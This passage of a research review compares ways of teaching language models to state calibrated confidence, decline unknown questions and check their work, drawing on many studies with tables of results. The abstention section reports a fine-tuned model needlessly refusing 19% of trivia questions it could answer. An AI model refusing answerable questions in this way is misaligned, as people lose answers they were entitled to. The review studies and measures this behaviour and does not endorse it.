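| The same confidence every time, chosen on the training set | 0.341 | 0.153 |

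The percentages did best on the questions with several right answers but no better than a constant on multiplication and division. The published scores imply that GPT-3 answered about 58% of those with several right answers correctly, so a constant confidence of 58% would have had a Brier score of 0.244. The fine-tuned model scored only slightly better than that, although it had to infer that these questions were easier. It was still underconfident, so it may have separated right answers from wrong ones better than its Brier score suggests, but Lin and colleagues do not report AUROC, which would measure this.

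The five "words" were names such as "john" and "sam", which worked slightly better than labels from "lowest" to "highest". GPT-3 could evidently learn to express confidence with words that had no such meaning before.

In the prompting experiment, Lin and colleagues put up to 50 training examples before each test question, drawing a new random set each time. With a fixed set, GPT-3 tended to copy the confidence in the last example. When the sets varied, its calibration was visibly poor with few examples, began to improve at 25, and came close to the fine-tuned model's at 50.

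The comparison favours prompting in one respect, because Lin and colleagues took the fine-tuned model's confidence from the text it wrote but averaged the prompted model's five most likely tokens, weighted by probability. Averaging helped the fine-tuned model only a little, improving the score for its percentages from 0.220 to 0.215 on the first set (lower is better), but they note that it makes more difference when there are few examples. The result therefore shows that 50 examples brought out a useful signal in GPT-3's probabilities, though the number a user read in its text might have been less reliable.

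### Surface cues or uncertainty

GPT-3 might have learned a crude rule, such as giving low confidence whenever a question contains large numbers. To check, Lin and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict confidence from the number of digits, the operation and the number format. It scored 0.297 on the questions with several right answers and 0.177 on multiplication and division, where lower is better. Both versions of GPT-3's fine-tuned confidence did better on both sets, though the five-word version was only slightly better on the first, at 0.290.

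They also looked for signs that GPT-3 already represented the relevant information. They trained a simple linear classifier on embeddings, the lists of numbers in which a GPT-3 model encodes a question and its answer. The classifier predicted fairly well whether answers to multiplication and division questions were right, scoring 0.140. The success of the 50-example prompt also supports the idea that GPT-3 already had this information, because 50 examples cover so few of the possible question types that GPT-3 could hardly have learned to judge difficulty from them alone.

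This evidence makes it unlikely that GPT-3 relied on only the crudest rules. It does not show that GPT-3 could tell when a particular answer was wrong, since knowing well which kinds of question it finds hard would explain all these results. GPT-3 did at least learn about its own difficulties, which differ from people's. The confidence it could express also depended on its training examples. The fine-tuned model appeared to write only percentages it had seen in training. Labels above 50% were rare in the multiplication and division training, which left the model badly underconfident on the easier questions.

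### An apparent disagreement

*Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) argues that prompting is not enough. The researchers asked LLaMA and Mistral models open-ended questions on 57 subjects, then prompted them for the probability that their answers were right. Larger and more capable models were not better calibrated. Their AUROC was slightly higher, but even the best of them scored far below the weakest model that the researchers had fine-tuned to judge answers.

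The two studies tested different kinds of prompt, however.

| | Lin and colleagues | Kapoor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned models | GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters | Open models with 7–13 billion parameters |
| Questions | Arithmetic | General knowledge and academic subjects |
| Prompt for confidence | Up to 50 examples with confidence labels | A request, without graded examples |
| Fine-tuning target | Accuracy on similar questions | Whether the particular answer was right |
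| Confidence after fine-tuning | A written percentage or word | A probability computed inside the model |

Kapoor and colleagues show that asking a model for its confidence works badly. This is compatible with the results of Lin and colleagues, who also found poor calibration when the prompt contained very few examples. Kapoor and colleagues did not test whether 50 graded examples would have helped, and smaller models might have benefited less from such a prompt than GPT-3 did.

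Their fine-tuning worked almost as well with about 1,000 graded answers as with 20,000. It also carried over to subjects that were nearly absent from the training data and, less consistently, to programming. On 62 easy programming problems, fine-tuning raised Mistral-7B's AUROC from 0.66 to 0.85 and cut its calibration error from 0.70 to 0.21. For two other models, AUROC rose but calibration error got slightly worse. One of them, LLaMA-2-7B, solved only two of the 62 problems, too few for its AUROC to mean much.

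Kapoor and colleagues tested for surface cues by replacing the answers in the training data with wrong ones while keeping the original labels. A model trained on this data can learn which questions tend to be answered wrongly, but not how to judge an answer. It did surprisingly well, though clearly worse than a model trained on the real answers, which had therefore learned both to recognise hard questions and to evaluate answers.

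Neither part requires self-knowledge. Mistral-7B learned to predict LLaMA-2-7B's errors better than LLaMA-2-7B learned to predict its own. This agrees with Moran and Whiting's finding that models mostly agree on what is difficult. Kapoor and colleagues also used separate weights for answering and judging, so they produced a good judge of answers rather than a model that doubts itself while it writes.

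### Later tests of stated confidence

Later work has repeated parts of both studies. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) gave three models three examples each. On grade-school mathematics, the examples improved every model's Brier score slightly, in the best case from 0.046 to 0.043. On TriviaQA, all three models got slightly worse, and a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity did better, scoring 0.10–0.12 compared with 0.12–0.28 for the prompted models. Three examples were also too few for GPT-3, so these results are weak evidence against longer prompts. *REHEARSE* (2025) puts a more compact alternative in the prompt, a summary of the model's own scored confidence judgements.

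Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, tested how far fine-tuning a model's confidence carries over to new questions and subjects. They trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B on general knowledge, school mathematics and trivia. To set the confidence labels, they measured how often a model's repeated answers agreed and converted this into the accuracy typical of that level of agreement. After training on all three subjects, GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.77 on new mathematics questions. It rose less in subjects the model had not trained on, from 0.71 to 0.75 in medicine and from 0.58 to 0.63 in law.

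The skill did not reliably carry over to a closely related task. Steyvers and colleagues showed the models two questions and asked which one they were more likely to get right. Training GPT-4.1-mini to rate single answers did not make it better at comparing questions overall, and training it to compare questions did not improve its ratings, although a model with a single sense of its own uncertainty should be able to use it for both tasks. Training on both tasks improved its ratings in new subjects further, to 0.79 in medicine and 0.66 in law. Joint training also improved Llama's ratings, but it made Llama's comparisons worse than training on comparisons alone did.

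When Steyvers and colleagues used raw agreement as the label, without converting it into accuracy, AUROC was about the same but calibration error was much higher (0.37 instead of 0.04 on mathematics). The conversion therefore corrected the level of confidence without improving discrimination, as did the one in Chaudhry and colleagues' method.

### Imitation and reward on the same model

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct comparison of imitation and reward as ways to train stated confidence. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested it on eight sets of mathematics questions and eight on other subjects. Their reward, taken from Damani and colleagues, gave a point for a right answer and subtracted a Brier penalty.

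For the imitation stage, they sampled 50 answers per question and labelled each answer with the average of the share of the 50 that were right and the answer's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 60% were right, the right answers got the label 80% and the wrong ones 30%. The model learned confidence from all of these answers but reasoning only from the right ones.

| Training | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, other subjects | ECE, other subjects |
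|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.719 | 0.344 | 0.657 | 0.469 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.732 | 0.315 | 0.642 | 0.515 |
| Imitation of confidence labels | 0.799 | 0.142 | 0.612 | 0.255 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 0.824 | 0.145 | 0.694 | 0.312 |
| Imitation, then reward with Brier penalty | 0.863 | 0.086 | 0.713 | 0.182 |

In mathematics, imitation and the Brier reward reduced calibration error equally well. Outside mathematics, imitation reduced calibration error more than the reward did, but it lowered AUROC below that of the untrained model. After imitation, the model expressed appropriately less confidence overall, but its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well. The reward improved both calibration error and AUROC. Differences in accuracy are unlikely to explain these results, because accuracy was similar, at 46.4% after imitation and 44.0% after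 the reward.

This is evidence that reward teaches discrimination that transfers better to new subjects, but Steyvers and colleagues' models also improved in new subjects after imitation alone. Those models were trained on three varied subjects instead of one, which may have helped. Wang and colleagues also designed their imitation stage as preparation for the reward stage. They balanced the training data so that every confidence level appeared equally often, regardless of how the model's actual success rates were distributed.

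The reward had a weakness of its own. Before training, Qwen3-8B gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than one answer in twenty, and it kept to a few high values throughout reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues explain this with a formula for how strongly training pushes on the score ηᵢ behind each confidence value:

∂J/∂ηᵢ = πᵢ(uᵢ − J)

Here πᵢ is the probability that the model states confidence value i, uᵢ is the average reward for stating it, and J is the model's average reward overall. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model says "95%" with probability 0.98 and "30%" with probability 0.02. The push towards "30%" is then 0.008. If the model gave both values equally often, the push would be 0.106, about 13 times as strong.

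The imitation stage helps by making the model state a wide range of confidence values, so the reward can favor some over others. Gandhi and colleagues combined examples and reward for a similar reason, to give reinforcement learning some checking to amplify. In Wang and colleagues' tests, starting with imitation improved average AUROC and calibration error under all five reward methods, both in mathematics and outside it.

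### The same comparison for abstention

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested several ways to get Llama-2-7b-chat to decline questions it couldn't answer, in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* They sampled ten of the model's answers to each question and counted the question as known only if all ten were right. The simplest method was to tell the model to say "I don't know", without giving examples. Supervised fine-tuning trained it on its own right answers and a standard refusal. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained it on pairs of better and worse responses. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method, used scores from a second model, trained on such pairs, as the reward.

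| Method | Right answers, TriviaQA | Fitting refusals, TriviaQA | Sum, TriviaQA | Sum, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 37.4% | 29.6% | 66.9% | 61.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.6% | 46.2% | 74.8% | 69.9% |
| DPO | 39.3% | 38.6% | 77.9% | 66.5% |
| PPO | 35.9% | 40.6% | 76.5% | 65.2% |

Fine-tuning made the model too cautious. It refused to answer 19% of all TriviaQA questions even though it knew the answers by the ten-out-of-ten standard. DPO and PPO restored many of the correct answers lost through fine-tuning.

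On Natural Questions, a set of Google searches that the model had not trained on, fine-tuning scored higher than both, mostly because of the scoring method. Llama met the strict standard for knowing the answer on only 25% of those questions, so a model that refused every question would have scored 75%, more than any of the trained models. The model that refused more often therefore had an advantage, whether or not it refused the right questions.

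Cheng and colleagues also tested the mismatch argument directly by fine-tuning Llama on labels built from other models' knowledge. The TriviaQA sum fell from 74.8% to 69.0% with labels from Mistral and to 61.9% with labels from Baichuan, which was lower than with the instruction alone. Part of the drop may come from the larger share of refusals in the other models' labels, since both versions of Llama trained on them refused far more questions.

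### Learning facts from a prompt or from training

Two broader studies compare how far models generalise from the same material when they learn it in different ways. They test knowledge and problem-solving, not confidence, abstention or self-checking, so applying their results to doubt is an inference.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts, either in its prompt or through fine-tuning. In one set, sentences named a fictional celebrity and then described them. The test gave the description and asked for the name. The model scored nearly 100% with the whole set in its prompt. After fine-tuning, it scored close to zero because it always preferred names that had appeared after a description during training.

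The gap was smaller in other tests. Fine-tuning produced some correct reversals when other facts in the data supported them. When the training data contained only one fact about a category, prompting had hardly any advantage over fine-tuning. A smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse with prompting than with fine-tuning on some questions, including simple logical deductions.

Epistemic habits are more like procedures than facts, so a preliminary experiment on procedures is more relevant here. Lampinen and colleagues invented rules for transforming mathematical expressions, a little like the rules for taking derivatives. With few examples, the model applied the rules better when the examples were in its prompt than when it was fine-tuned on them. Its performance kept improving with more fine-tuning data but changed little with more examples in the prompt.

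They also narrowed the gap by giving a model the training data in its prompt, having it write down what followed, and adding these inferences to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on the larger set often did better than prompting. Similarly, a developer could show a model a few examples of checking, prompt it to check its work the same way on many kinds of problem, and then train it on the results. This resembles self-distillation. The model would probably still need some feedback on whether its checks were right.

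### Transfer at increasing distance

In *The Generalization Spectrum*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning using 64 competitive programming problems. They gave Qwen3-4B-Thinking a worked solution in its prompt, fine-tuned it on worked solutions, or rewarded it for programs that passed every test. They then tested it on the same 64 problems and on four sets of variants, each less similar to the originals than the last.

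A model that has learned its training problems more thoroughly usually does better on other problems too. To allow for this, Zhang and colleagues saved copies of the models during training and compared copies that solved about the same share of the original problems. The table shows results for the point at which both trained models solved about 60% of those problems.

| Method | Original problems | Same problem in C++ | Same task, new story | Same category | Unrelated problems |
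|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 24% | 29% | 24% | 22% |
| Matching example in the prompt | 65% | 57% | 63% | 17% | 10% |
| Fine-tuning on solutions | 61% | 41% | 31% | 19% | 22% |
| Reinforcement learning | 60% | 54% | 38% | 33% | 35% |

The prompted model scored high in the first three columns partly because its task was easier. Its prompt contained a Python solution to the same underlying problem, while the trained models had to recall or reconstruct one. When the example came from a different problem, the model did worse than it did with no example. Randomly chosen examples lowered accuracy even on the original problems, from 26% to 21%. In contrast, Yoon and colleagues found that randomly chosen traces improved stated confidence, perhaps because examples of how to judge an answer need not match the question as closely as examples of how to solve it.

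Fine-tuning taught the model solutions it could hardly use once the story changed. It also damaged other skills. On average, 17.6% of the fine-tuned model's C++ programs failed to compile, compared with 5.5% after reinforcement learning. When the model imitated its own correct solutions, the rate was 6.8%, and its gains carried over better to distant problems. Much of the harm therefore came from imitating someone else's text, as the exposure bias argument predicts.

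Reinforcement learning's lead depended on the conditions. When Zhang and colleagues compared copies of the model that solved only about 40% of the original problems, fine-tuning did better in C++, scoring 41% against reinforcement learning's 34%. With 256 training problems, or with a different 8-billion-parameter model, the two methods performed about equally, both on problems from the same category and on unrelated ones. The evidence that reinforcement learning helps is therefore stronger for near variants than for distant ones.

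### What has transferred, and at what cost

The last three rows concern knowledge and problem-solving.

| Method | What the model learned | How far it carried over | Cost or side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded examples in the prompt | Confidence in arithmetic answers (Lin and colleagues) | To new kinds of arithmetic | About 50 examples in front of every question |
| Fine-tuning on confidence or correctness | Better calibration and discrimination (Kapoor and colleagues; Steyvers and colleagues) | To new subjects, but not reliably from rating answers to comparing questions; discrimination fell outside mathematics in Wang and colleagues' test | 1,000 or more graded answers, often with repeated sampling |
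| Fine-tuning on refusals | Declining unknown questions (Cheng and colleagues) | To a second set of factual questions, though scoring there favoured caution | Needless refusals on 19% of trivia questions |
| Reward with a confidence penalty | Better calibration and discrimination (Wang and colleagues) | From mathematics to other subjects | Repeated graded attempts; confidence stays on a few high values |
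| Fine-tuning, then reward | The best calibration and discrimination of the methods compared (Wang and colleagues) | From mathematics to other subjects | Both stages of training, with 50 sampled answers per question before the reward |
| Facts or solutions in the prompt | Invented facts (Lampinen and colleagues) and programs (Zhang and colleagues) | To reversed facts and retold problems, but not to different problems | Long prompts; poorly matched examples lower accuracy |
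| Fine-tuning on facts or solutions | The same material | Often not to reversed facts; to a new programming language more than to a new story | More programs that fail to compile |
| Reward for working programs | Programs (Zhang and colleagues) | To a new language and story; to unrelated problems only in some tests | Repeated attempts and a test suite for each problem |

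## Observations of released models

The experiments described so far tested what methods can do under controlled conditions. Researchers can also study released models, usually trained on a much larger scale, to see what developers' training has produced in practice. They can count thousands of unprompted checks in these models' traces and measure how often a check improved the answer.

### Checks after the first answer

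Kang and colleagues collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. Four of the models had learned mainly from rewards and four from distillation. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, picked out every line that gave an answer to the problem, and the researchers counted the text between one answer and the next as a check. In a test of this procedure, people agreed with 94% of 426 answers that a model had picked out.

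Corrective checks were mostly under 2% of all checks. Nearly all the rest were confirmatory, in both distilled and reward-trained models. Checking used 17–48% of a model's tokens and raised its accuracy by 1.4–3.5 percentage points.

These shares understate how useful the checks were, because a check cannot correct an answer that is already right. When Kang and colleagues made Qwen3-8B stop at its first answer, it used 30% fewer tokens, but its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, which means a quarter more errors. The small model used to detect first answers may have caused some of the extra errors by stopping the reasoning too early.

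A fairer measure is how often the next answer is right when the current one is wrong. Kang and colleagues report this rate only for models they fine-tuned themselves, and it was about 4–6%. The released models also checked more on easy problems than on hard ones, the reverse of what we would expect if they checked where it was most useful.

The count excludes any doubt a model expresses before its first answer. A model that notices and fixes a mistake halfway through a solution is credited with a good first answer rather than a corrective check. The figures therefore cover only checks made after an answer is finished, and could understate how much the models correct themselves while working.

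### More checks in the training data

Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to find out what student models learn from traces with many checks. They chose correct traces in which the right answer appeared more than six times, made versions cut off at each answer from the first to the sixth, and had the original model write the endings. Each of the six training sets contained 28 million tokens, so the set with the fewest checks covered 6,754 problems and the set with the most covered 3,405.

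Students that learned from the most checks scored 4.05 points higher than those that learned from the fewest. Better first answers account for 3.75 of those points and later checks for only 0.3, although the students used 5,636 more tokens per problem on checking. Kang and colleagues suggest that a trace with several checks shows several ways to reach the same answer, which makes the student more likely to find one on the first attempt. Li and colleagues' students learned well from traces whose checks contained wrong arithmetic, which also suggests that traces with checks help in some way other than teaching accurate checking.

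Better checking before the first answer could still account for part of the 3.75 points. The students wrote about the same amount before that answer whichever set they learned from, so they probably did not check more at that stage, but they may have placed their checks better.

Most of the checks in the training sets would have confirmed a right answer, so the sets were a poor test of whether students can learn to correct mistakes. Kang and colleagues therefore found about 6,000 problems for which Qwen3-8B had written both a trace with at least one corrective check and a trace in which every check confirmed a right answer. They trained students on different mixtures of the two kinds of trace.

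| Share of traces with a correction | Llama: next answer right after a wrong one | Qwen: next answer right after a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 4.1% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 4.5% |
| 100% | 5.3% | 3.6% |

The mixture had no clear effect on the students' accuracy or ability to correct themselves. This fits the exposure bias argument, since the corrections were of Qwen3-8B's mistakes, not the students' own. However, a trace with one correction may also contain many confirmations, so the students may have seen too few corrections to learn from.

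Self-correction is also weak on tasks whose answers can't be checked as definitely as a sum. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to invent trick questions for a psychological test. Each question had to have an answer that seems obvious but is wrong, and could not copy a known question. When a question failed, the model had to explain why, write itself advice and try again.

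The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%. But the scoring kept every question that had passed and let the model replace the others, so the share could not fall. If the advice had not helped and retries had succeeded as often as first attempts, the share would still have reached 41% (0.23 + 0.77 × 0.23). The researchers classified 120 failures, and in 97 of them the retry had the same kind of fault. The models marketed for their reasoning did no better than the others. Other language models judged the questions and agreed only moderately with human graders, so the exact rates are uncertain.

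### Doubt without a visible error

Kim and colleagues looked at a wider range of corrections, including those made before the model had given any answer. They separated corrections that followed a visible error, such as a contradiction, from those made because of doubt alone. GPT-5 classified the corrections, using only responses that ended in a right answer. For the last column, GPT-5 judged a separate sample of 80 responses per reasoning model to see whether the reasoning had actually gone wrong when the model expressed doubt.

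| Model | Corrections after a visible error | Corrections from doubt alone | Doubts about reasoning that was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 475 | 256 | 37.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 471 | 209 | 23.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 576 | 179 | 20.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 484 | 138 | 15.8% |
| Six ordinary models together | 108 | 16 | – |

Each of the ordinary models wrote 4,800 answers, so 16 corrections from doubt alone is very few. All four reasoning models in the table learned to reason by distillation, so the tendency to doubt without a visible reason can come from imitation, whatever its quality.

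The last column, the share of doubts that were justified, averages 24.4%. This is hard to interpret without knowing how often the reasoning was wrong in general, which Kim and colleagues do not report. Doubts that are justified 24% of the time are better than chance if the model's reasoning is wrong at 10% of comparable moments, but no better than chance if it is wrong at 24% of them. A higher error rate may also explain why the weakest of the distilled DeepSeek models has the highest figure, since more of a model's doubts will be justified if it makes more mistakes, even if it doubts at random.

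Imprecise doubt can still be useful, since a needless recheck usually does little harm. Suppose a recheck repairs wrong reasoning with probability r and spoils right reasoning with probability s. On average, 24.4% of doubts fall on wrong reasoning, so doubt improves the results if 0.244r is greater than 0.756s. A recheck must therefore be at least 3.1 times as likely to repair wrong reasoning as to spoil right reasoning. In Kang and colleagues' study, all eight models' final answers were more accurate than their first answers, so repairs outnumbered losses, although the study did not look at the same doubts.

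Kim and colleagues defend noisy doubt by arguing that a hidden error gives a model nothing else to react to. They had GPT-5 examine 9,644 wrong answers from five ordinary models, and it found that 58% had broken down into loops, invented facts, changes of topic or incoherent steps. They count all of these as hidden errors. That label fits an invented theorem, but it fits a loop less well, because a loop is visible in the text and the model failed to act on that sign of trouble.

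### Does longer reasoning mean more checking?

Hu and colleagues argue that distillation passes on the appearance of effort without its function. They measured how closely the length of a model's reasoning matched the time people took on arithmetic, logic and common-sense problems. The correlation was 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1 and averaged 0.34 for six students distilled from it, compared with 0.53 for the students' ordinary counterparts. The fall from 0.53 to 0.34 is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.011).

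These correlations are weak evidence about self-checking. A model can write more because it restates the problem, tries several methods or repeats itself, and Hu and colleagues did not measure how much of the text was checking. They also counted only the marked reasoning section for the distilled models but the whole response for the ordinary ones, so the lengths are not directly comparable.

Human response time is a doubtful standard as well. The mismatch argument implies that a model should check most where it is likely to be wrong, which may not be where people are slow. The distilled models solved about 98% of the arithmetic problems, so they had little need to work longer on the ones people found hard. Across all the problems, the distilled models were right more often than their counterparts (90.0% against 85.7%), even though their effort looked less human. Hu and colleagues acknowledge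 that psychologists still dispute whether the length of a trace reflects real computation at all.

They attribute the students' low correlation to a "Linear Inflation Law", by which distillation makes a model's responses about 2.44 times longer however hard the problem is, but such a law cannot explain it. The correlations use the logarithm of length, so multiplying every length by 2.44 would add the same amount to every logarithm and leave the correlation at 0.53. The students' reasoning must have grown by different amounts on different problems, in a pattern that had little to do with how long people took. The figure of 2.44 comes from comparing each model's average length per unit of accuracy, so it does not describe individual problems.

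Evidence suggests that the students did not copy how their teacher, DeepSeek-R1, divides its effort among problems. Across individual problems, the length of their reasoning correlated with DeepSeek-R1's at only 0.32, slightly below the 0.39 for the ordinary models.

### Behaviours that students inherit

Distilled students resemble their teacher much more closely in the kinds of step they take. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReJump*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro turn each trace into a tree of partial solutions and label every move between them as calculation, verification or backtracking. For each trace, they calculated how likely each kind of move was to follow each other kind, then scored how similar these probabilities were between models. A score of 1 means two models follow the same pattern.

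On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.77 for similarity to DeepSeek-R1, and the version distilled from R1 scored 0.88. On the Game of 24, a puzzle much like Countdown, similarity rose from 0.87 to 0.91. The distilled models explored, verified and backtracked more, as R1 does, but the solutions they reached were no more likely to be correct than before distillation.

The score does not measure what a check contains. Two models get the same score if both verify after every third calculation, even if one catches its errors and the other approves everything. Zeng and colleagues point out that the order can also differ, because a model that checks throughout and one that checks only at the end can produce similar probabilities. The result agrees with Hu and colleagues' if a student can learn which kind of step tends to come next without learning which problems need more of those steps.

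Zeng and colleagues saw a similar effect when they put examples in the prompt. They gave two ordinary models up to three of DeepSeek-R1's traces, and the models' checking and backtracking on MATH-500 moved steadily closer to R1's pattern, but their accuracy did not improve consistently.

Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, compared Qwen models with their distilled versions. They trained a sparse crosscoder, which breaks down the internal activity of two models into a shared set of patterns and shows how strongly each pattern belongs to either model. They found patterns specific to the distilled models that were active when a model questioned its reasoning or verified a result.

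When researchers switched off such patterns, words like "Wait" became much less likely in the distilled model but stayed about as likely as before in the original, so the patterns help cause the wording. The difference between the models is less informative, because the researchers switched off only patterns more specific to the distilled model. They also did not test whether the distilled model corrected fewer errors without these patterns. Strengthening a single pattern made a distilled model check its answer to "What is 5-1?" several times, so the pattern can produce checking even when none is needed.

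The original model may already have had part of this mechanism. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, found that Qwen2.5-1.5B questioned its own reasoning in only 0.6% of its answers to MATH-500. When they gave it passages written by its distilled version, each cut off just before the distilled model had written "wait", it expressed doubt after 18.6% of them. In both models, internal activity before a word like "wait" differed clearly from activity at similar points where no doubt followed.

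Some difference of that kind is inevitable, since a model's internal activity determines its next word, so the difference alone does not show that the model had detected an error. The better evidence is that strengthening the difference raised accuracy by up to 12%, while weakening it shortened answers by over 32% with little loss of accuracy. A larger part of distillation's effect may therefore be to make a rare behaviour common, which is also how Li and colleagues interpret their results on training with reasoning traces.

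### Better calibrated but still overconfident

The strongest evidence in favour of released reasoning models is the calibration of their stated confidence. Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families on six sets of 1,000 questions. They report that the reasoning models did better on every measure of calibration in 33 of the 36 comparisons. They also found that placing reasoning traces in ordinary models' prompts helped those models.

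The exact count is doubtful. The published results for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3's thinking mode, are identical in every table that lists both, so one set may have been copied by mistake. The full tables contain another exception, in the row below for mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro. Leaving out Qwen3 and counting this exception gives 26 out of 30, still a clear advantage.

R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is the most relevant of the six models because it learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. The table compares it with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

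| Questions | ECE, ordinary → distilled | AUROC, ordinary → distilled |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.769 → 0.782 |
| NonambigQA | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.720 → 0.749 |
| SuperGPQA, mathematics | 0.230 → 0.115 | 0.621 → 0.677 |
| SuperGPQA, other subjects | 0.431 → 0.245 | 0.522 → 0.537 |
| MMLU-Pro, mathematics | 0.094 → 0.105 | 0.806 → 0.842 |
| MMLU-Pro, other subjects | 0.230 → 0.039 | 0.636 → 0.654 |

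Calibration error fell sharply in five of the six rows. In the last four rows the distilled model was also more accurate, which reduces an overconfident model's calibration error even if its confidence stays the same. Accuracy hardly changed on the two trivia sets, so the model must have become less overconfident there.

The distilled model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones improved much less, by an average of 0.03 in AUROC. This gain depended on having the model always choose its most probable word. With the random sampling recommended for this model, its AUROC on the two trivia sets was 0.767 and 0.716, no better than the ordinary model's. In this comparison, distillation made the model less confident but not much better at recognising its mistakes. GLM-Z1, another of the reasoning models, improved more clearly on TriviaQA, from 0.675 to 0.777.

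Qwen3 allows a cleaner comparison, because the same weights can answer with or without long reasoning. When Yoon and colleagues asked the model to express its confidence in words alone, turning on long reasoning reduced its calibration error on TriviaQA from 0.169 to 0.079 and raised its AUROC from 0.673 to 0.778. The improvement therefore depends on the reasoning the model writes at the time. However, R1-Distill-Qwen and two other models rarely assessed their own confidence when asked, until the researchers started the assessment for them.

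Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion about four reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The models often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. This doesn't really conflict with the study by Yoon and colleagues, who only asked whether reasoning models do better than ordinary ones. The reasoning models in that study also seldom stated confidence below 55%.

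Mei and colleagues found that calibration error was high wherever accuracy was low. For Gemini, the correlation between the two across five sets of questions was −1. One would expect this from a model whose confidence doesn't change with the difficulty of the questions. If its confidence is always 90%, its calibration error is 0.3 when it gets 60% of the questions right and 0.6 when it gets 30% right. Claude's correlation was weaker, at −0.69.

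More reasoning helped only when it led to better answers. On graduate-level science questions, raising the reasoning effort of Claude and o3-mini from low to high increased accuracy by 10.8% and reduced calibration error by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, accuracy rose slightly, but calibration error rose more because the models became more confident in their wrong answers. When a model cannot recall a fact, longer reasoning can still produce more arguments for its guess.

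Some of the models could find weaknesses in their reasoning when told to look. Mei and colleagues gave Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini their earlier traces in a new session and asked them to identify flaws and state their confidence again. This improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but worsened Claude's. A request to reconsider that didn't mention flaws slightly increased the average error. Part of the benefit may come from the models generally lowering their confidence, which would also explain why the strictest version of the request increased the error on one of the easier sets.

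None of these four models is a distilled student, so their overconfidence does not come from imitating a reasoning model. It fits the earlier point that rewarding only right answers does not train a model to report its confidence accurately.

### Guessing in the newest models

Models released in late 2026 differ widely in how readily they guess. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests released models, runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of the questions a model fails to answer correctly on which it gives a wrong answer instead of declining:

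wrong answers / (wrong answers + declined questions)

In October 2026 the firm reported a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November it reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. For a model that answered 60 of 100 questions correctly, a rate of 59% would mean about 24 wrong answers among the other 40, and a rate of 4% would mean fewer than two.

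Training on the published questions is unlikely to explain the gap. When Artificial Analysis revised the test in October, scores on its public and private questions were almost perfectly correlated across 86 models.

A low rate does not show that a model knows its limits, because a model also lowers its rate by declining questions it could have answered. Those questions add to the declined questions and not to the wrong answers. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that does not reason before answering. It presumably declines almost everything it is not sure of, including some questions it would get right. Judging Gemini 4 Argon fairly would require a second pass like the one described earlier, in which a model must answer the questions it declined.

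Artificial Analysis also publishes an overall index, which runs from −100 to 100 and is 0 when a model gives as many wrong answers as right ones. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort scored 43 and answered 67% of the questions correctly. If the index is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model got about 24% wrong and declined only about 9%, a guessing rate of over 70%. A model can therefore score well through broad knowledge even if it often guesses when it doesn't know the answer. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports the same pattern in an older Google model, which led the first version of the test because of its accuracy, even though its hallucination rate stayed high.

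### Why released models cannot isolate the teaching method

Google's recent models guess far less than its older one apparently did, but the scores do not show what changed. Developers could reduce guessing by adding refusals to the fine-tuning data, rewarding abstention, penalising wrong answers or instructing the model in the prompt. A model's score may reflect all of these, along with its size, its original training data and the effort setting used in the test.

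A teacher and its students also differ in more than how they were trained. DeepSeek-R1 learned from rewards and its students from imitation, but it is also far larger than any of them. If it divides its effort more sensibly, its size could be the reason. Hu and colleagues compared the students with instruction-tuned counterparts of the same size, but most of the students were not trained from those counterparts.

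Zeng and colleagues compare a more closely matched pair, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B, which are the same size and from the same family. QwQ, which they class as trained by reinforcement learning, explored and verified more than the distilled model, and also kept going more often after finding the right answer. But the two models had different developers, training problems and amounts of training, any of which could affect how much a model checks.

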